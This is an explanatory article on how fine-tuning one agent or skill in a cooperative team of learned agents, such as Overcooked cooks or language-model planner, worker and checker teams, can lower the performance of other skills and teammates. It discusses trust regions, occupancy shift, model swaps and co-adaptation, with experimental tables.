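# Why fine-tuning one capability in a cooperative team degrades others

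## Cooperative teams, targeted updates and the damage they can do

In machine learning, a cooperative team is a group of two or more learned agents that work on one task and succeed or fail together. Developers often improve such a team by fine-tuning, or further training, one agent or one skill at a time. Sometimes the skill they target improves but something they did not try to change gets worse. For example, a planning agent may write better plans while the team finishes fewer tasks. This happens partly because a single network can lose old skills as it learns new ones. The rest of the explanation is specific to teams, where each agent's behaviour is part of the conditions under which the others work.

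One example of a cooperative team is the pair of cooks in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). The cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery gives both players 20 points, regardless of who carried the soup. In one layout, neither cook can serve a soup alone, and they have to pass onions and dishes across a counter.

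The other team consists of three language models. A planner breaks a request into steps, a worker carries them out with tools such as web search or a code interpreter, and a checker reads the result and accepts it or sends it back. *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system called AgentFlow, which has a fourth module that writes the final answer.

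Each agent follows a policy, a learned rule that turns its observations into actions or messages. A cook's policy takes in the state of the kitchen and assigns a probability to each of six actions: four moves, waiting, and "interact". A planner's policy takes in the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, and therefore to every plan those fragments could form. A team can use a shared policy, with one set of weights for all roles, or isolated policies, with a separate set for each role. The shared reward is the single score that all members receive, such as the 20 points for a soup.

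### Training one agent further

Fine-tuning by imitation starts from recorded examples of good behaviour and adjusts the weights until the policy gives those examples a high probability. Carroll and colleagues used the simplest form, behaviour cloning, to build a model of human cooks from recorded games. Reinforcement learning needs no examples. The agent acts and receives a reward, and training raises the probability of the actions that came before high rewards.

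In a team, the choice between imitation and reinforcement learning can matter a great deal. Imitation data may come from outside the team, while the reward in reinforcement learning inside the running team also depends on what teammates do with the agent's output. Li and colleagues tried both methods on AgentFlow's planner and left the other modules fixed. Training the planner to imitate GPT-4o, a stronger model, lowered average accuracy on six benchmarks, initially 38.5%, by 19.0 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 17.2 points. They did not test the planner by itself, so the drop could come from worse planning or from a worse fit with the other modules. Replacing the planner with GPT-4o itself raised accuracy by 5.8 points, so GPT-4o's plans suited the other modules well enough, which favours worse planning as the explanation.

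Developers often want to limit how far an update moves a policy, and the usual yardstick is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose a planner sends half its steps to web search and half to the code interpreter, and an update changes the split to 90 to 10. The divergence is about 0.51 from old to new and about 0.37 from new to old, so the direction matters. Reinforcement learning on language models commonly maximises the expected reward minus a constant times the KL divergence from a reference model. A trust region is stricter and sets a fixed limit on how far a policy may move in one update. *TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets that limit at 0.01, averaged over the messages of the agent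 in training.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead restrict how the weights can change. Training leaves the original weight matrices frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to some of them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 trainable numbers, under 1% of the matrix's 16.8 million. This saves memory and makes the change easy to remove, but it doesn't confine the change to one skill, because a small addition to a matrix can alter its output for every input.

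### Where the damage appears

A targeted update is further training, or an edit, meant to change only one agent or one skill. Collateral damage is a loss after such an update in a skill, agent or team property that the update was not meant to change. It can appear in the updated agent's other skills, in teammates whose weights did not change, or in how the team divides its work.

Losses in the trained agent's own skills are the easiest to look for. Single models have them too, such as the alignment tax, which is general capability lost when developers train a model to follow human preferences. Total scores can hide these losses. *You Only Align Once* (2026) describes a language model fine-tuned to cooperate and then retested on unrelated work. It solved 83 of 164 programming problems both before and after, but it had gained 13 problems and lost 13 others. Some of those changes may be ordinary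 variation between runs, but a developer who needed one of the lost 13 would still be worse off. In *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026), a trained team kept improving at regression, the prediction of numbers, while its classification scores fell back to where they had started. The paper says this is likely because the model that graded the agents during training gave higher marks on regression tasks.

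A teammate can get worse when its inputs change, even if its weights stay the same. If the planner begins to write longer plans, the worker receives instructions unlike the ones it handled before and may fail more of them. Testing the worker alone on plans saved before the change will not reveal this problem.

Damage to the division of work is harder to see, since it belongs to no single agent. It differs from coordination breakdown, in which agents that are each still competent no longer fit their actions together. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, one cook stands beside a finished soup and a stack of dishes, while the other faces a pot that still needs an onion. The best joint plan is for the first cook to add the onion and the second to serve the soup. The first cook reaches for a dish instead. Its partner, which expects the best plan, goes to fetch a dish too, and the pot stays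 short of an onion even though both know how to make soup. *CooperBench* (2026) found a similar problem among coding agents. Pairs that had to build two features together succeeded less often than one agent that built both. On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Nobody had updated those agents, so their poor coordination does not count as collateral damage. It would count if the same agents had worked well together before an update.

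In role collapse, agents stop playing distinct roles, so one agent does the whole job or several do the same part of it. Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2026), in *MEAL*, show a kitchen where one cook loads the pot, plates the soup and delivers it while the other wanders about. Whether this hurts the team depends on how much the idle role contributed. In *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026), one language-model team that revised its own written skills went from 3.20 active roles per session to 1.40, while its score rose from 63.0 to 76.8.

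Load imbalance means that work is spread over the agents far more unevenly than before, or than the task needs. For example, a planner that used to write five steps might now write forty, so that the worker runs out of time halfway through and the checker has nothing to check. An uneven load alone is weak evidence of damage. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured teams of a planner and an executor (another name for the worker) and found that the executor typically cost about six times as much per task as the planner. A team's load should therefore be compared with the same team's load before the update.

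### When a better agent makes a worse team

One agent follows policy A and its teammate follows policy B. The team return J(A, B) is the average total reward the team collects when the two policies run together. This return depends on both policies, so A has no fixed value independent of B.

In a hypothetical team, a planner A writes plans for a worker B. Expert graders test A on its own by scoring its plans for completeness. Fine-tuning turns A into A′, which writes longer plans with a fallback for each step. B was trained on short plans and loses track of which step it is on in long ones. B′ is a version of the worker trained on long plans.

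| Planner | Planner's own test | J with worker B | J with worker B′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before the update | 70 | 72 | 68 |
| A′, after the update | 85 | 60 | 82 |

The update raises the planner's score on its own test by 15 points but lowers the team's return J by 12, even though the weights of the worker, B, have not changed. With a different worker, B′, the same update raises J by 14. The return therefore cannot be a sum of one term for the planner and one for the worker, because the update would then change J by the same amount with any worker.

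The result with B′ in the last column also shows that the new plans from A′ are good for a worker that can follow them. This rules out one possible explanation for the 12-point loss, that the graders reward completeness but the team has no use for it. If that were the cause, A′ would be a poor planner for any worker.

Jiang and colleagues filled in tables of this shape with real measurements. For both the planner and the executor, they used either a small or a large model from the same family (Qwen3.5, with 4 or 27 billion parameters). They ran every combination on FinanceBench, a set of questions about financial documents, and SWEBench, a set of software repair tasks.

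| Team accuracy (%) | Both small | Large planner, small executor | Small planner, large executor | Both large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench | 28.7 | 20.0 | 60.0 | 57.3 |
| SWEBench | 28.2 | 40.3 | 19.8 | 47.6 |

The SWEBench row matches the invented example, given margins of two to three points on each figure. The larger executor lowers the team's score by 8.4 points with the small planner and raises it by 7.3 with the large one. The FinanceBench row is less clear. The larger planner lowers the score by 8.7 points with the small executor and by 2.7 with the large one, which is within the margins, so the larger model may simply write less useful plans for that task. Neither row includes a separate test of the planner or the executor, so parameter count has to stand in for "better on its own".

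### The ideal test and its substitutes

An ideal test of collateral damage would start with a trained team. The experimenter would score each agent's skills separately on stored inputs, measure the team return on every kind of task, and record which agent does what. They would then update one agent on one capability while keeping the other agents frozen, and repeat every measurement on the same tasks. A comparison team would get the same amount of further training on its old material, because any training changes a network somewhat. Repeating the experiment with several random seeds would show how much of the change is due to chance.

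Few published experiments do all of this. The evidence comes mostly from four designs that each supply a part of it.

In sequential updates, researchers train a team's agents in turn. Xie and colleagues did this with three language models that had separate weights, and tested the team on the kinds of mathematics, logic and planning problems it was training for. A fall in those scores shows that the updates interfere with one another, but not how they affect skills outside the training. AgentFlow comes closer to testing this. Li and colleagues trained only its planner, on search and mathematics questions, and also tested the team on science questions, where accuracy rose from 56.5% to 63.5%. Updating one agent can therefore improve skills the update did not target, so damage to other skills is a risk that researchers need to measure, but it is not certain.

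Component swaps replace one agent with another, as in the tables from Jiang and colleagues. Xie and colleagues also tried a swap mid-training, replacing a 1.5-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one. The team's score on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, immediately fell by 18% and then slowly recovered. Swaps isolate the fit between agents well because the other agents stay the same. But the new agent differs from the old one in every skill and habit, whereas a targeted update is supposed to change only one.

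Prompt patches change an agent's instructions but not its weights. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, added five worked corrections to the prompt of one module in a four-module customer-service system. When they patched the module that caused the most failures, results got worse with two of three model families. Forgetting in the weights cannot explain this decline, so the design helps separate causes, but it cannot reveal damage that only weight changes produce. *Trace2Skill* (2026) counts side effects, which most such studies do not, though it covers text edits to an agent's skills rather than a team. One edit fixed 57 tasks and broke 21; another fixed 26 and broke 46. Most of the breakages were unrelated to the failure that the edit addressed.

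The remaining design trains a team on new tasks and then retests it on the old ones. Tomilin and colleagues do this with long sequences of kitchens, but all the cooks learn at once, so a lost skill can't be traced to a single agent. Cao, An and colleagues (2026) come closest to the ideal test in *One Policy, Many Bodies*. They took simulated characters that had learned to carry tables together, taught them to carry boxes, climb stairs with a load and follow a route, and then measured the original table task again. However, they retested only one of the old tasks. Their characters also share a policy, so an update to its weights affects every member of the team, leaving no unchanged teammate to observe.

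## How updating one agent changes the situations its teammates face

Longer plans from an updated planner can lower the completion rate of a worker whose weights stay the same. Suppose the worker completes 80% of tasks that come with a short plan and 40% of those that come with a long one. The old planner writes short plans for 90% of tasks, so the worker completes 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76% of them. The updated planner writes short plans for only 30% of tasks, so the worker completes 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 40 = 52%. The drop comes entirely from the larger share of long plans, since the worker's completion rate on each kind of plan is unchanged.

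Occupancy is how often a team running its current policies meets each situation, and occupancy shift is the change in those frequencies when a policy changes. Over a longer task, the shift spreads as the worker passes more unfinished answers to the checker and the checker sends more complaints back to the planner. Even the updated agent can face situations that were rare during its training.

An update can also change what follows from a teammate's action. Take two cooks, A and B, who move at the same time. Let s be the state of the kitchen, a and b their actions, and P the rule of the game that gives the probability of the next state s′. If A follows the policy π_A, the kitchen behaves towards B according to

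$$P_B(s' \mid s, b) = \sum_a \pi_A(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

The rule P stays fixed, but P_B changes whenever π_A does. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this more generally, noting that a teammate's new policy can alter an agent's effective dynamics while the environment stays the same. B's best action may change too, which is why *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) and much earlier work call this the moving target problem. Researchers mostly study it during joint training, when every agent is still learning and can adapt, but after a targeted update the teammates are frozen. They may also have adapted to their partner's old errors, though the worker in the example loses 24 points without having done so.

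Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, came close to isolating how inputs affect an unchanged model. They had one language model take over a series of linked tasks from another, such as buying products that had to be compatible and fit a budget. The incoming model read full transcripts of the earlier sessions. The researchers compared its scores with those from runs in which the same model, with the same weights, had done the earlier sessions itself. Transcripts from a weaker model generally lowered its score, and transcripts from a stronger one generally raised it. The differences shrank but remained when the researchers kept only pairs of runs with the same successes and failures in every earlier session, so the predecessor's mistakes explain only part of the effect.

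The incoming model also picked up the earlier model's habits. In the shopping tasks, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that read a 4-billion-parameter model's transcripts mentioned the budget and checked its work almost as rarely as the smaller model did. The small model gained about 35 points on shopping when it read the large model's transcripts. Replacing the small model's transcripts with summaries raised the large model's average score from 23.7 to 29.9, still below its score with its own history. The models worked one after the other and nobody fine-tuned them, so the study doesn't measure how often a targeted update has these effects. But it shows that changing a fixed model's inputs can make it perform worse or better.

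### A conversation as the state of the team

TeamTR, Xie and colleagues' training method, is based on a mathematical description of this shift in teams of language models. The state is the shared text, which contains the task and every message so far. At each turn, a router picks one agent to write a message while the others do nothing. The whole message counts as a single action. It is added to the shared text and becomes part of the state for whichever agent writes next. In the main experiments, the three agents take turns in a fixed order.

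For a team policy π, they define the occupancy of a state s as

$$d^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t \Pr_\pi(s_t = s)$$

Here t counts turns, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that gives later turns less weight. A discount of 0.9 corresponds roughly to a conversation of ten turns.

The trust region keeps the KL divergence from the old agent to the new one, averaged over the contexts the current team encounters, at or below δ. The divergence for a whole message equals the expected sum of the divergences for its tokens (word fragments), so a trainer can estimate it with little computation by sampling messages from the old agent and comparing the probabilities that the old and new versions give each token.

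The limit on one agent's messages also limits how far the team's occupancy can move. For any quantity f that has a value in each state, such as the worker's chance of success there, the change in its average obeys

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi'}}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}[f]\right| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\sqrt{\delta}\;\max_s|f(s)|$$

where π′ is the team after the update. The proof has two main steps. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, converts the KL limit into a limit of √(δ/2) on how much the probability of any event can change. With δ = 0.01 that is about 0.07, so the chance that the agent's next message mentions a deadline, say, can change by at most about 7 percentage points on average. The second step lets these changes accumulate over turns. One different message can send the rest of the conversation down another path, and each later turn gives a new opportunity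 to diverge. That accumulation produces the factor γ/(1−γ), which is 9 when γ is 0.9.

### Why old transcripts mislead the next update

Developers who improve a whole team usually update its agents one at a time. To save computing time, they can record one batch of rollouts, which are complete runs of the team on its tasks, and use it to train every agent. The second agent then trains on conversations involving the old version of the first agent, and the third trains on conversations involving the old versions of both.

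A standard identity in reinforcement learning shows where the error enters. Write J(π) for the team's expected return and A^π(s, a) for the advantage, which is how much better action a is in state s than the old policy's average choice there. Then

$$(1-\gamma)\,\big(J(\pi')-J(\pi)\big)=\sum_{s} d^{\pi'}(s)\sum_{a}\pi'(a\mid s)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The right-hand side averages the advantage over the states in the new team's conversations, weighted by d^π′. The trainer doesn't have those states before making the update, so it has to use states from an earlier team's conversations. An update that looks good on the earlier team's states can lower the return on the states the new team will meet.

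If the trainer reruns the team after every update, its rollouts are never more than one update behind. Xie and colleagues prove that the total improvement over a stage, in which each of n agents gets one update, is then at least

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i \;-\; C\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{\delta_i}\Big)\;-\;\text{estimation error},\qquad C=\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

L_i is the gain that update i appears to make on fresh rollouts, δ_i is its KL limit, and A_max is the largest possible size of an advantage. If the trainer reuses the rollouts from the start of the stage, update i also suffers from the shifts that all the earlier updates caused. The sum in brackets then becomes

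$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{\delta_i}\;+\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k<i}\sqrt{\delta_k}$$

With a limit of 0.01 for every agent, each square root is 0.1. With fresh rollouts, the bracketed sum is 0.3 for a team of three and 0.8 for a team of eight. Reusing rollouts adds 0.1 for each pair of an earlier and a later update. Three agents make three pairs, which raises the sum to 0.6, and eight agents make 28 pairs, which raises it to 3.6. The penalty therefore grows in proportion to team size with fresh rollouts and roughly with the square of team size with reuse.

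A version of the problem was already known for smaller policies, for which Kuba and colleagues had developed trust-region methods that update agents in turn. *Order Matters* (2023) explains that naively updating agents in turn on the same rollouts loses the guarantee that each agent's update improves the team, although summing the bounds still gives a guarantee for the whole stage.

The theory is informative about growth, but its bounds are too loose to be useful at these settings. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the occupancy bound for a single update is 1.27 times the largest value of f. A success rate lies between 0 and 1, so it can't change by more than 1 anyway. Measuring the rate from its midpoint halves the bound to 0.64, which is still very loose, and a second update raises it to 1.27 again.

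The guarantee of improvement includes a penalty of 12.7 times A_max for one update. *SAT* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on a similar method, proves that an update within a KL limit δ can raise the return by at most A_max√(2δ)/(1−γ), or 1.4 times A_max here. The penalty is nine times the largest possible gain, so the guaranteed improvement is below zero for every update. TeamTR therefore treats the version of the bound that it logs during training as a diagnostic. Experiments are needed to test whether real teams follow the predicted growth.

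### Fresh rollouts and small steps in practice

To test that growth, Xie and colleagues trained teams of two to eight identical 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 models for 30 stages and tested them on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. One group of teams reused the rollouts from the start of each stage, and the other collected new ones after every update. Both groups had the same number of rollouts per stage and the same limit of 0.01. For each update, the researchers measured the gap between the gains estimated from old and fresh rollouts, then added up these gaps over each stage. They averaged the results over three random seeds.

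| Agents | Accuracy, reused rollouts (%) | Accuracy, fresh rollouts (%) | Gap, reused | Gap, fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.1 | 83.5 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 79.5 | 85.2 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 75.8 | 86.1 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 71.2 | 86.8 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 66.3 | 87.2 | 1.02 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 58.7 | 87.9 | 1.89 | 0.15 |

The researchers fitted a power of team size to each gap and report exponents of 1.94 for reused rollouts and 1.07 for fresh ones, close to the predicted 2 and 1. A straight-line fit to the logarithms of the averages in the table gives somewhat steeper growth, about 2.3 and 1.2. The exact exponents therefore depend on the fit, but the gap grows faster with reused rollouts in both. The gap for reused rollouts is also about 0.07 per pair of agents at every team size, which is consistent with the double sum.

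The accuracy columns matter more to a developer. Adding agents raised accuracy slightly with fresh rollouts, but with reused rollouts each added agent lowered it, and a team of eight scored 23 points below a team of two.

The problem persisted with stronger models. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, a team of three 8-billion-parameter models scored 71.1% with reused rollouts and 88.1% with the full TeamTR method. A mixed team of 8-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models scored 77.8% and 92.5%, respectively. The researchers then removed or changed parts of the method for the first team. The coordination score they used measures how much the agents agree on correct answers.

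| Training variant | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | Coordination score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, limit 0.01 | 88.1 | 89.1 |
| New rollouts only after every second update | 79.3 | 79.2 |
| Old rollouts with importance weights | 74.5 | 74.8 |
| Old rollouts throughout | 71.1 | 71.5 |
| Limit of 0.001 | 82.5 | 85.2 |
| Limit of 0.1 | 75.1 | 70.1 |
| No limit | 68.3 | 62.3 |

Even with fresh rollouts, the team did about as badly without a step limit as it did with old rollouts, given a spread of around three points between seeds. A single unrestricted update can apparently change an agent so much that even rollouts collected just before it poorly represent its behavior afterward. Removing the limit also lowered coordination (by 27 points) more than accuracy (by 20 points), which fits the idea that the agents were becoming less well matched to each other. The order of the updates hardly mattered,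 with accuracy between 86.9% and 87.5% for the three orders tested.

Importance weighting reuses the old rollouts instead of collecting new ones, giving more weight to those that the new team would be more likely than the old team to produce. A conversation's weight is the product of probability ratios, one for every message from an agent that has changed, so a few conversations can get almost all the weight. In a team of five, by the fifth update, the old batch was only as informative as a fresh batch 4% of its size, and one conversation had a weight of 4,582.

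Collecting new rollouts for training on AIME problems used only 11% more tokens than reusing old ones (158.3 million against 142.5 million), and each update took about 12% longer. New rollouts also helped on τ-bench, where agents call software tools that change the state of a task. The team's success rate in a single attempt rose from 45.6% with reused rollouts to 52.9% with new ones, and a stricter score over four attempts rose from 13.8% to 19.7%.

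Old data is not always this harmful. In *T²PO* (2026), a language-model agent learned to shop on a simulated website, and training stayed largely stable even though some of the data came from slightly older versions of the agent. The agent had no teammates in training, and its data lagged because collection and learning ran in parallel. A small lag may therefore be tolerable even though several large changes to different agents are not.

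Larger teams may also need smaller steps. *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (2022) studied policies trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that clips how far each action's probability can change. It found that the team's total movement grew almost in proportion to the number of agents, even though each agent had the same clipping range. In TeamTR's terms, eight agents would each need a limit of about 0.0014 to keep the bracketed sum at 0.3, its value for a three-agent team. The experiments suggest that this limit is overcautious, since eight agents trained well at 0.01 and the three-agent team learned less at 0.001.

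### Replacing an agent with a stronger one

Xie and colleagues trained a team of three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, for 20 stages, then replaced the smallest with an 8-billion-parameter model from the next generation, Qwen3. The team's score on AIME 2024 immediately fell by 18.3 points. The swap was a much larger change than one training update, and it shows what can happen when the size of a change isn't limited.

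Much of the trouble came from formatting. Some Qwen2.5 set-ups insert default instructions before a conversation, while Qwen3 set-ups may not. Qwen3 can write its reasoning in specially marked blocks that the older models don't use, and the two generations can format tool calls differently. When agents share a text, all of this becomes part of their teammates' input. The researchers corrected these differences one by one and repeated the swap.

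| Corrections made, added in order | Immediate drop (points) | Accuracy at stage 40 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 58.2 |
| Same standing instructions for all agents | 12.1 | 67.5 |
| Marked reasoning blocks switched off | 8.7 | 73.1 |
| Tool calls converted to one format | 6.2 | 76.8 |
| Short alignment training | 2.9 | 85.3 |

The alignment training used 500 contexts from the old team's conversations to train the new 8-billion-parameter model to imitate what the 1.5-billion-parameter model had written there. It stopped once the KL divergence between the two models fell below the usual limit. The new model therefore started out acting like the weaker agent it had replaced, then improved in small steps. It ended 27 points ahead of the uncorrected swap. Resetting and retraining the whole team within the same remaining budget scored lower than the aligned swap.

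The full procedure removed 15.4 of the 18.3 points, 12.1 of them before alignment began. The split might differ if the corrections came in another order. Still, a developer whose team gets worse after a model upgrade should check the message format before assuming the agents need retraining.

The swap also doesn't show which agent was failing. The two remaining models received messages in an unfamiliar style, but the new model was also responding to an unfamiliar conversation. Both would lower the team's score, but only the first is a case of an unchanged teammate performing worse.

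In the SAT experiments, Xie and colleagues tested a wider range of replacements in a team of three 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, each time with a step limit and further training. Replacing two of the models with 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models raised the average over three benchmarks by 10.4 points. Replacing one with an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which is from a different family, lowered the average by 0.6 points. A team trained with the LLaMA model from the beginning scored 1.0 point below the original team, so behavior the teammates had learned with the original model probably doesn't explain the 0.6-point loss.

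Similar losses occur when a model's surroundings are partly ordinary software. *MuninAI* (2026) reports that on AstaBench, a benchmark for scientific research agents, putting a frontier model into existing agents modestly improved a generic agent but lowered the scores of several specialised ones. MuninAI's developers found that their software worked unchanged with another model from the same family but needed changes to work with a model from a different family.

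### What a step limit leaves unprotected

A trust region that limits the average divergence can allow a large change in a rare situation. Suppose a planner in a customer-service team has always asked for confirmation before a refund, and refunds make up 1% of its contexts. After an update, it asks only 37% of the time. The KL divergence in those contexts is log(1/0.37), or about 1. If nothing else changes, the average over all contexts is just under 0.01, which is within TeamTR's limit. The theory in *SAT* applies the limit to every state instead, but in practice Xie and colleagues check a high quantile of the measured divergences, which can still miss large changes in the rarest contexts.

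The protection is even weaker for skills that do not appear in training. TeamTR measures divergence on the conversations the team has during training. If those are all about mathematics, the limit does not directly restrict what the same agent writes about refunds. The alignment step has a similar gap because it brings the new agent close to the old one only on contexts like the 500 examples.

Collateral damage often affects those other skills, which most of the TeamTR comparisons don't test. The comparisons also measure teams after every agent has been updated, so they don't show what a single targeted update does to frozen teammates.

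Quadratic growth in team size also requires several updates in a row. A developer who trains only the planner, once, faces the shift from that update and no double sum. The larger penalty becomes relevant if the developer later trains the worker, and then the checker, on the same conversations logged with the old planner. That could easily happen in a product where different groups maintain different agents and train them on a shared archive.

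The TeamTR theorem assumes that only one agent acts at a time, so it does not directly cover agents that write simultaneously, make overlapping tool calls or work on separate branches of a shared document. The theory in *SAT* allows simultaneous actions and still gives a penalty proportional to team size. However, its algorithm reuses rollouts from the start of each stage and corrects them with importance weights capped at 1. The error from that correction is counted in a separate term, which may also grow with team size, so the proportional penalty does not show that reuse is safe when agents act simultaneously.

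## How teammates come to depend on an agent's errors

Suppose agent A estimates how many minutes each job will take, and agent B turns the estimates into a schedule. A always guesses 10 minutes too high. B trained alongside A and learned to subtract 10, so the schedules come out right. A developer then fine-tunes A until its estimates are only 2 minutes too high. B still subtracts 10, so every job now gets 8 minutes less than it needs, and the schedules are worse even though A's estimates are more accurate.

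This is co-adaptation, in which agents come to rely on each other's particular habits, including errors. Unlike the worker that received more long plans, B still gets familiar numbers, but their meaning has changed. An estimate of 50 minutes used to go with a 40-minute job and now goes with a 48-minute one. A monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs could miss the problem. Another partner that used A's estimates without adjusting them would benefit from the update, since its error would fall from 10 minutes to 2. Version-swap tests, which run old and new agents in every combination, check for this pattern.

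Retraining B solves the problem here, because B can learn to subtract 2 instead. But suppose the update had left A wrong by 2 minutes in a random direction. A's typical error would still fall from 10 minutes to 2, but B could no longer remove it, because B could not tell whether a given estimate was too high or too low. Even after retraining, the team would be off by 2 minutes on every job. It used to be exact because A's old error, though larger, was predictable, so B could correct for it.

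This problem predates teams of language models. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) describe correction cascades, in which developers adapt a model to a slightly different problem by training a second model to correct its output, and perhaps a third to correct the second. A cascade can reach an "improvement deadlock", where making any one component more accurate makes the whole system worse. They call the general principle "changing anything changes everything". They also warn about undeclared consumers, which are systems that read a model's output, for example from log files, without its developers knowing. The developers therefore can't check whether an update will disrupt those systems.

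The dependent component does not have to be a learned model. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, imagine a finance department that uses a text-recognition model to read receipts. The staff keep a list of fake company names, such as "G00gle llc." with two zeros. Engineers retrain the model on a larger and messier set of handwriting. Its overall accuracy rises, but it starts to read some zeros as the letter O. It now reads the fake name as "Google llc.", which is not on the list, so the fraudulent receipt gets through.

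### When retraining the teammate does not help

*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studies whether retraining is always enough. It defines a self-defeating improvement as an update that improves a model on its own test but worsens at least one model that uses its output, even after developers retrain that second model with the same learning algorithm. In the scheduling example, the change to a random error is self-defeating, but the change from 10 to 2 is not, because retraining repairs the damage.

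To find out where the harm comes from, they divide the second model's error into three parts. Let v be the upstream model, such as a planner, and w the downstream model that uses its output. R is the expected loss on the downstream task, and w∘v means w running on what v produces. Then

$$R(w\circ v)-R(w^*)=\underbrace{R(w^\dagger\circ v)-R(w^*)}_{\text{upstream error}}+\underbrace{R(w^\dagger_H\circ v)-R(w^\dagger\circ v)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{R(w\circ v)-R(w^\dagger_H\circ v)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

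Here w* is the best possible solution to the downstream task, w† is the best possible use of v's output, and w†_H is the best use that a model of w's type can make of that output. If the team gets worse after v is updated and w is retrained, at least one of the three terms must have grown.

Upstream error grows when v's new output contains less of the information the downstream task needs. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs. It may get better at this by treating all dogs alike, which ruins its output for a second model that has to identify breeds. Retraining the second model can't recover information that the first no longer passes on.

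Approximation error grows when the upstream model's new output is more informative but the downstream model, w, is of a type that can't use the extra information. In one of the paper's illustrations, the downstream model can only separate two classes with a straight line. An upgrade moves the upstream predictions closer to the truth, but the true boundary between the classes is curved, so the retrained line separates them less accurately than the old one did.

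Estimation error grows when the downstream model w could in principle use the new output but has too little data to learn how. In the illustration of this case, the downstream model can draw curves but has only six training examples. A developer could reduce estimation error by collecting more data and approximation error by using a more flexible downstream model, but would have to change the upstream model to reduce upstream error.

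A third agent creates another possibility. If w receives input from two models, u and v, the best version of v depends on what u does. Wu and colleagues therefore split off part of the upstream error as compatibility error, the loss that arises because v isn't the best possible partner for u:

$$\text{compatibility error}=R\big(w^\dagger\circ(u,v)\big)-R\big(w^\dagger\circ(u,v^\dagger_u)\big)$$

where v†_u is the best partner for u, and w† makes the best possible use of whichever pair it receives. An update to u can raise this error without any change in v.

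An update can hurt the team by removing errors that used to cancel a teammate's. Suppose u and v both estimate the length of a job, and whenever u is too high by some amount, v is too low by the same amount. Their average is always exact, even though each estimate has a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 minutes. An update then makes u five times as accurate, cutting its typical error to 2 minutes, but leaves its errors uncorrelated with v's. Even if w is retrained to weight the two estimates optimally, the team's typical error rises from zero to about 1.96 minutes.

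The update can also make u too similar to v. For example, suppose two checkers look for 100 faults in a piece of work. The stronger one finds 80. The weaker one finds 30, including the 20 that the stronger one misses, so together they find all 100. Training the weaker checker until it finds the same 80 as its partner raises its own score by 50 but lowers the team's by 20. Wu and colleagues suggest that such links can arise in practice when the training targets are related, such as whether people will click on an advertisement and whether they will then buy the product.

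### Better depth estimates, worse detectors

Wu and colleagues tested the idea on part of a system that a self-driving car might use. One model compares images from two cameras and estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts from one image to the other. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones. A fixed formula converts the disparities into a cloud of points in space. Two separate detectors then use this cloud and the images to find cars and pedestrians.

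The researchers trained two versions of the disparity model, an old one that minimised the error in depth (distance from the camera) and a new one that minimised the error in disparity, which is also what the model's own test measures. Depth equals a constant divided by disparity. With a constant of 400, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and underestimating it by one pixel puts the object 0.26 metres too far away. An object 50 metres away has a disparity of 8 pixels, and the same mistake puts it 7 metres too far away. Training on depth error therefore penalises the same disparity mistake more heavily for distant objects.

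As expected, the new version had a lower average error on the disparity test, 1.21 compared with 1.28 for the old one. Its error fell from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres but rose from about 1.1 to 1.2 beyond that. The researchers trained two designs of detector on the output of each version and scored them by average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. They measured overlap with the true positions both in three dimensions and from above.

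| Detector and view | Cars, old → new | Pedestrians, old → new | Pedestrians, detector trained only on those within 20 m, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-RCNN, 3D | 39.9 → 38.8 | 34.4 → 27.6 | 30.5 → 34.2 |
| Point-RCNN, from above | 50.3 → 49.3 | 38.5 → 31.5 | 34.1 → 38.8 |
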